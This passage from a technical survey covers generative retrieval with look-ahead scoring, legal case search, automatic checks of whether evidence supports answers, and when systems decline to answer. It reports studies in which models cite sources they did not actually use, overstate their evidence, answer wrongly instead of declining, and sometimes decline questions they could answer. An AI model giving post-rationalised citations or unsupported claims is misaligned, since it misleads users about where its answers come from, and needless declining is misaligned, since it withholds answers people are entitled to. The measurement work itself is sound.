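Look-ahead takes less computation when the model generates short document identifiers instead of text. Zeng and colleagues give each passage two identifiers. One is a sequence of eight codes, which the model generates with constrained beam search. The other is an unordered set of 64 tokens that represent the passage's content.

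Before the beam search starts, a single run of the model gives every token in the vocabulary a weight for the query. Adding up the weights of a passage's 64 tokens gives it a quick score, $s_{\text{quick}}$, and the 1,000 passages with the highest quick scores form a shortlist. Each opening $c$ in the beam search then gets a bonus:

$$s'(c) = s(c) + \max_{d \in D_c} s_{\text{quick}}(q, d)$$

Here $s(c)$ is the ordinary score of the opening $c$, and $D_c$ is the set of shortlisted passages whose codes begin with $c$. An opening with no shortlisted passage gets no bonus.

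Ordinary beam search can drop an excellent document because the other documents with the same opening are mediocre, a weakness that Wu and colleagues analysed. Taking the maximum addresses this, since one good passage is enough to give its opening the full bonus. Zeng and colleagues also tried the average and the minimum, but the maximum worked best.

Mekonnen and colleagues re-ran the released system on MS MARCO and came within 0.002 of every main result in the original paper. They report mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant passage is at rank one, 1/2 at rank two, and so on down to rank ten. The system scored 0.386, against 0.385 originally. It scored 0.350 without the bonus and 0.303 when ranking by the quick scores alone, so neither signal by itself matches the two combined.

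Engineers may find the comparison with a wider beam more useful. With the bonus, a beam size of 10 scored 0.380, compared with 0.350 for a beam size of 100 without it. The quick scores took about 8 milliseconds per query and 4 GB of extra memory, whereas going from 10 beams to 100 added more than 220 milliseconds. However, the quick scoring goes through every passage, and Zeng and colleagues expect to need approximations for collections of billions of passages.

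**When the query is misspelt.** The bonus can help only if the right passage is on the shortlist. To test this, Mekonnen and colleagues altered the queries without changing their meaning and checked how many of the top 100 shortlisted passages stayed the same:

| Change to the query | Mean reciprocal rank | Top 100 unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.362 | – |
| Words reordered | 0.350 | 77% |
| Paraphrase | 0.300 | 57% |
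| Synonyms | 0.268 | 46% |
| Misspelling | 0.215 | 31% |

(The unaltered score in this test is lower than the 0.386 of the main reproduction, so the rows are comparable only with one another.)

A misspelling changed more than two-thirds of the top 100 and cut the score by about 41%. Mekonnen and colleagues suggest that a typing error makes the tokeniser split a word into unusual pieces, which no longer match the tokens for the right passages. They describe the shortlist as brittle, but a further test suggests that it causes only a small part of the loss. When they decoded the misspelt query with the shortlist from the correctly spelt one, the score recovered only 0.015 of the 0.147 lost to the misspelling. The decoder itself handled the misspelt query badly. Repairing the shortlist would not fix that, but correcting the spelling before the search would help both the shortlist and the decoder.

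The drop isn't peculiar to look-ahead. RIPOR, the earlier system without it, lost about 48%, while recent dense retrievers lost 18–26%.

Queries in another language fail more severely. On an English collection, Dutch, French and German queries scored about 0.1, and Chinese queries scored 0.027. Machine translation of the queries raised the scores to 0.22–0.23 for the three European languages and 0.160 for Chinese. Training the model to give foreign queries the same token weights as their English versions helped less, and hardly at all for Chinese. Translation also needs no change to the index, so it is the obvious fix to try first.

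RetroLLM may have a similar weakness, since its extra clues are individual words that SPLADE-v3 derives from the question. RetroLLM's five question sets weren't designed to test this.

### Learning better opening words

Another approach is to train the model to begin its output with relevant text. *LegalSearchLM* (Kim, Lee and Hwang, 2025) applies this to Korean criminal law. A lawyer supplies the facts of one case, and the system searches 1.2 million cases for similar ones. The model generates legal elements (short statements of facts that can affect a judgment) under an FM-index constraint, and the system returns the cases that contain them.

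One of their examples is a defendant who sold manipulated images of celebrities between September 2020 and March 2021. Another case is relevant if its defendant also created such images and distributed them for profit. A case in which someone posted similar images without selling them falls under a different provision. But a description of the facts tends to begin with the date. If the decoder starts with "September 2020", the constraint limits it to cases that mention that month, whatever the crime.

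Kim and colleagues therefore had a language model extract the legal elements from each case and produce versions of them that begin with a legally informative word. They trained the search model to generate these elements from the same case's facts, so they didn't need lawyers to match pairs of cases by hand. The trained model searches without a separate retriever or reranker.

On a test with 411 types of crime, 68% of the first five results were relevant. The figure was 62% for SAILER, a dense retriever trained on legal documents; 51% for BM25, a standard keyword search; and 48% for Contriever, a general dense retriever. KELLER, a reranking system that runs several times per case, reached 70%, though Kim and colleagues caution against a direct comparison.

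To see whether the method works on unfamiliar crimes, the researchers trained one version on sexual offences only and tested it on embezzlement, traffic and employment cases. It scored about 15% higher than a model trained on all types of crime to generate random stretches of the case. This supports training on legal elements, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the opening words, because the random stretches differ from the legal elements in content as well as in how they begin. The scores for single categories also need caution, because the paper gives two different figures for traffic offences, 0.47 and 0.75.

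In this test, a case is relevant if it involves the same charge under the same provision, which a program assigned from the case records. Kim and colleagues also built a stricter test, in which details such as the scale of the offence and the defendant's arguments must match too. On the stricter test, 35% of LegalSearchLM's first five results were relevant, compared with 34% for BM25, which needs no training or language model.

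## Checking that the evidence supports the answer, and declining when it does not

Better steering makes relevant passages more likely, but a relevant passage may still not answer the question, as with the line about repairs to the Arden bridge. A person or a program therefore has to check the answer against the evidence before the user sees it, and the system needs a way to decline to answer.

### Judging one answer by hand

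Reading the answer first makes weak evidence look better than it is. Someone who has just read "1974" will spot that year in the line about repairs and may not notice that the bridge closed in that year instead of opening. A safer order is:

1. Hide the answer and read only the question and the evidence.
2. Decide whether the evidence settles the question. If it does, write down the answer it gives.
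3. Reveal the system's answer and decide whether the evidence entails it.

Step 2 is the test that Joren and colleagues call sufficient context. In one of their boundary cases, a text says Bob's mother was born in New York, which doesn't establish where Bob was born. In another, a text says Ali lives in Paris. This doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it does if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. They also count contradictory evidence as insufficient.

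Rashkin and colleagues had raters read the output before the evidence, to guard against vague wording. A short answer such as a year or a name is unlikely to be vague, so the greater risk is that someone who has already seen the answer will find support for it that the evidence doesn't contain.

Keeping the two decisions separate also shows which part of the system failed. For the question "When did the bridge at Arden open?":

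| Evidence | System's answer | Settles the question? | Entails the answer? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge at Arden opened in 1931" | 1931 | Yes | Yes | None |
| "The bridge at Arden opened in 1931" | 1974 | Yes | No | The model misread good evidence |
| "The bridge at Arden closed for repairs in 1974" | 1974 | No | No | The search found the wrong line |
| "The ferry at Arden stopped running in 1931" | 1931 | No | No | The search failed, though the year is right |

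Each part of a multi-part question needs its own verdict. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored answers this way and found that answers that overstate the evidence were especially hard to judge. For example, according to the reference material, many job sites prohibit bots, but the model answered with an unqualified "No". A careful rater has to check words such as "many", "most" and "may" as well as names and dates.

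### AutoAIS and its errors

AutoAIS, the support score reported for RICHES, automates step 3. It uses an entailment model, which takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. The first text is all the copied evidence, joined together. The second is a sentence built from a template, such as 'The answer to the question "When did the bridge at Arden open?" is "1974".' Jain and colleagues used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters.

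(In the template that Jain and colleagues print, the evidence has the label "hypothesis" and the sentence has the label "premise", the reverse of normal usage. Anyone who reuses it should test a few obvious cases first, because entailment in one direction doesn't imply entailment in the other.)

AutoAIS is much more reliable for comparing systems than for evaluating single answers. Bohnet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between AutoAIS scores and human ratings of whole systems. For individual questions, the correlation was much lower and varied from system to system, and they advise against reading much into any single score.

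A little algebra shows how both results can hold. Suppose a checker passes a share $t$ of supported answers and a share $f$ of unsupported ones. If a share $s$ of a system's answers has support, the checker will pass

$$m = f + (t - f)\,s$$

of them. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, one verdict in ten is wrong. But $m$ rises in a straight line with $s$, so the checker would still rank systems perfectly, provided that its error rates were the same for all of them.

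The errors do more damage when a program uses the checker to choose evidence. If none of ten candidate passages supports the answer, and the checker wrongly passes each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Bohnet and colleagues saw a similar effect in systems that picked the passage with the best AutoAIS score. These systems did worse with human raters than their AutoAIS scores predicted.

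These checkers also tend to err by passing sentences that the evidence doesn't support. *RARR* (2022) reports this tendency, along with a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) reports correlations with human judgement on small samples of 0.54 to 0.90, depending on the measure and the question set. *Verify with Caution* (2025) concludes that checkers of this type aren't yet reliable for some uses without adjustment. It also cites evidence that they rely on surface features, since rewording a claim without changing its meaning can change the verdict.

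Slobodkin and colleagues found that the entailment model usually used for AutoAIS agreed with their human raters more closely than its intended successor did. Counting yes-or-no verdicts also matched the raters better than averaging probabilities.

### General language models as checkers

Many newer checkers are general language models given instructions and a few examples. Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on step 2, using their 115 difficult question-text pairs. Given one worked example, it labelled 93% correctly. An entailment model labelled 83% correctly, even with the reference answer. A sufficiency checker needs no reference answer, so it can run on live questions.

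*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checks AI-written summaries using five labels instead of two. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each summary into single claims and compared each claim with the cited pages. It then labelled the claim according to whether the pages state it outright, support it in broader terms, support it in one place and dispute it in another, contradict it, or don't address it. Two people relabelled 100 of the verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98.

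That is an impressive result, but humans checked only 20 of the verdicts that gave the top label, which went to about 85% of all claims. One of the 20 was too generous, so the true error rate for that label could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 25%.

In Mohammadi's pilot, the scores depended heavily on which model judged the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B answered the same questions, and a judge model decided whether they had handled each part correctly. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku scored 54% and Llama 44%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the same answers scored 30% and 32%. Sonnet, the stronger judge, found many more unsupported additions in both sets of answers. Mohammadi also labelled 30 parts by hand without seeing the verdicts. Haiku's verdicts matched 20 of these labels, and Sonnet's matched 22.

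Some scores also penalise a system for correctly declining to answer. RAGAS faithfulness, a common measure, is the share of an answer's statements that the context supports. Mohammadi found that it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

### An answer can have support and still come from memory

A model may write that the Arden bridge opened in 1931 because it learned the year in training, and then cite a line that gives the same year. The line supports the answer but did not influence it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such a citation post-rationalised. It defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement.

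They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to cite sources. After it answered a question, they took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to an unrelated document, and asked the question again. Adding the phrase doesn't make the document evidence for the answer, so the model shouldn't cite it.

The model cited a randomly chosen document containing the phrase in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, which overstates the result. The 57% is how often the model cited a document in which the phrase had been planted, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The test does show that the model matches strings when it chooses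 what to cite, which is the same mistake a program makes when it accepts the Arden ferry line because it contains "1931".

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama 3.1 8B decide to cite a document. They ran the model on pairs of prompts, one with a relevant document and one with an irrelevant one, and swapped internal values between the runs to see which ones changed that decision. Much depended on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive factors. The model can therefore decide whether to cite in parallel with answering, without basing that decision on the answer, at least in this small model and on simple one-fact questions.

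A more direct way to test whether the model used the evidence is to change a fact in it. For example, an engineer can change "1931" to "1957" in the line about the opening and ask the question again. If the answer becomes "1957", the model used the line, but if it stays "1931", the answer came from memory.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often six open models of up to 14 billion parameters answered from memory instead of from the passage. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory, and within one model family the rate generally rose with size. The four larger models cited a passage in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their other answers, so a citation doesn't indicate whether the model used the passage.

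For one 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of answers counted as memory rose from 4.6% when the false date was 2–5 years off to 16.3% when it was 120–200 years off. Some of these answers may be sensible rejections of an absurd date. The largest model often reported the altered date and then added that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues also found that their first version had changed the passages but not the titles, which left the true date visible and roughly doubled the measured rates.

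Removing a passage is a weaker test than altering it, because the model can often get the same answer from another passage or from memory. Abbas and colleagues measured how well different signals identified answers that came from memory, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing passages one at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed word with and without the passages averaged 0.79, which is still not accurate enough to act on. This comparison mostly detects whether the model has memorized a fact, and a model can take its answer from a passage even when it has. *ProvenAI* (2026) removed one source at a time and describes a case where a cited source had little influence while seven uncited ones changed the output.

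Entailment checkers scored no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a support check finds no mismatch. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it does not explain their result. They had removed the true date from every passage, so no passage could support an answer from memory, and a support checker should have rejected those answers. The entailment model instead scored them slightly higher on average than answers that followed the passage. Searching the passage for the date would have worked far better. For anyone using AutoAIS, the more worrying finding is that such models can overlook a changed number.

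How much it matters that the evidence influenced the answer depends on the purpose. A reader checking whether the bridge opened in 1931 can read the line given as evidence, which is equally good wherever the model got the year. But a model that answers from memory and then searches for supporting text may skip a line that contradicts its answer, and it will keep giving the old answer after someone corrects the collection.

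When a system writes its evidence first, it is easy to test whether the answer depends on that evidence. The engineer changes the year in the copied evidence of a finished output and has the model continue from there, to see whether the answer changes too. The model can continue even though the altered line isn't in the collection, because the constraint no longer applies once the answer starts. The test doesn't work on answer-first output, where the model writes the answer before the evidence.

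### What models do when the evidence falls short

Giving a model passages can make it less likely to decline. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions when given no passages and 52% when given them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Part of this drop is expected, because passages let the models answer more questions. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

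Those models date from 2024, and they also answered 35–62% of the questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against declining whenever the passages fall short. They combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to predict wrong answers, and used a threshold on that prediction to decide when to decline. Among the answers still given, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%. Their goal was accuracy, however, and a correct guess from insufficient passages is still a failure if every answer must have support.

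Later work suggests that instructions can greatly reduce unsupported claims. Mohammadi gave the two models reference material that covered only some parts of each question. Without instructions about the gaps, Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama on 90%. A short instruction to answer only from the material and state which parts of the question it didn't cover cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The stricter judge put the reduced rates at 2% and 9%, and also found unsupported additions in 17% and 19% of the parts that the material did cover. This was a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person, but the effect is far too large for those limitations to explain.

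The same kind of instruction works poorly when the evidence is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models that could decline if the passages didn't contain enough information. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage had a plausible false name or date in place of the right one. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error. A support check wouldn't catch these answers, because the passage does support them. Comparing the answer with what the model remembered cut the rate to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers.

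Some types of search can make missing evidence easier to notice. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. A system that searched by exact words and logical conditions declined 82.8% of the time and gave wrong answers 8.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 12.8% for one that also searched by similarity of meaning. The proposed explanation is that an exact search can return nothing, which suggests that the evidence may be missing, whereas a similarity search always returns something. A constrained decoder has the same weakness, because it also always returns something.

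Models can also decline too often. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined questions despite having enough information to answer them. The rate was 12% for one large open model and tended to be higher for smaller ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. A test set should therefore include questions the collection can answer as well as questions it can't, because a system that always declines would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions alone.

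### How often a widely used system goes beyond its sources

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are free-form text generated from web pages, which they cite. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 by submitting popular searches. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support in the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, conflicted with each other on 1.4%, and didn't address 7.0%. One summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the source, the mission would only loop around the Moon.

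The 7.0% may be too high, because the checker didn't have the cited pages from social media sites. The summaries averaged about 13 claims each, so an 11% rate of unsupported claims means about 1.4 per summary. The quality of the cited websites had almost no relation to the share of claims they supported, so choosing better sources wouldn't fix the problem.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a much higher rate, with a third of claims unsupported. About 91% of 1,609 summaries gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Oumi sells tools for building checkers like the one it used, so it has an interest in finding problems. Two features of the test also push the rate up. First, the questions came from SimpleQA, which, as The Decoder points out, consists of questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Second, Oumi's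 checker compared claims only with the excerpts that Google's links pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues' checker used the whole page, so Oumi's would miss support elsewhere on the page.

Oumi ran 158 questions with both an older and a newer Gemini model. The newer model answered 94% correctly, up from 89%, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. A model can therefore become more accurate while its evidence gets worse. These figures may soon be out of date, because The Decoder reports that a later version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made up far less on another test.

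### Giving a constrained decoder a way out

While the constraint is on, a decoder can't write "I don't know", so the engineer has to add another exit.

One option is a special "no evidence" token that the constraint always permits at the start of a quotation. The token is easy to add, but its score is hard to compare fairly with a quotation's. Raw scores give short outputs an advantage. For example, a single token with a probability of 0.02 scores higher than a seven-word quotation whose words each have a probability of 0.5, because $0.5^7$ is 0.008. Renormalised scores give quotations the advantage instead, because forced steps don't lower a quotation's score. The engineer would have to adjust the token's score using questions with known answers, and train the model or give it examples to teach it when to use the token.

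The larger problem is that when the model starts a quotation, it doesn't yet have the text that follows. It can assess the evidence more reliably after copying it, when the constraint is off and it can write "The evidence does not answer the question". One way to force a choice between answering and declining, used in Setiawan's experiments, is to require every output to fill in a field with "answer" or "abstain" before giving an answer. The decoder blocked anything else.

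Another option is to decline when the allowed probability, the share of the model's prediction that the constraint permits, falls below a threshold. In the example about the capital of France, a threshold of 0.02 would have stopped the search just before "America". But it would also reject the right line about the Arden bridge if the model didn't know the year and gave "1931" a probability of 0.01. The rule would work worst on private or new documents, where people most need a search. It would also accept irrelevant text that is predictable. There seems to be no published test of such a threshold. A low allowed probability makes more sense as a reason to check an output closely than to reject it.

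The most dependable way to decline is to check the answer after decoding. A separate model checks whether the evidence is enough to answer the question, then compares the answer with the evidence. It should be given exactly the text that the user will see. If it reads the whole passage but the user gets only "18 years of age or older", it may approve an answer that the user can't verify. If the system tries its other beams after a failure, the engineer should limit how many, because each extra candidate is another chance for the check to approve an unsupported answer.

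### An invented audit

This example uses made-up numbers to show the benefits and drawbacks of a check. A system answers 200 questions, and people judge whether each answer is correct and whether the evidence supports it. A checker then passes 90% of the supported answers and 10% of the unsupported ones, and the system declines to answer the remaining questions.

| Answer | Before the check | Returned after the check |
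|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 90 | 81 |
| Correct but unsupported | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong but supported | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong and unsupported | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 108 |

Before the check, 110 of the 200 answers had support (55%) and 120 were correct (60%). After the check, 99 of the 108 returned answers had support (92%) and 84 were correct (78%). The other 92 questions (46%) went unanswered, including 36 that the system had answered correctly before the check. Most of those 36 answers had no support, so a user couldn't have told them from the wrong ones by reading the evidence.

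A better checker would hardly improve accuracy. Of the 24 wrong answers that remain, 18 are supported by documents that are wrong or out of date. A perfect support checker would return all 110 supported answers, of which 90 (82%) are correct. Raising accuracy much above 82% requires better documents.

The audit also shows how to correct an automatic score. The checker passed 108 of 200 answers, or 54%. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the true share of supported answers:

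$$s = \frac{m - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.54 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.55$$

This works only if people have measured $t$ and $f$ on answers from the same system. A false-pass rate of 10% measured on 90 unsupported answers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the search. If only 20% of the answers had support, the same checker would correctly pass 18% of all answers and mistakenly pass another 8%. The system would decline 74% of questions, and only 69% of the answers it returned would have support.
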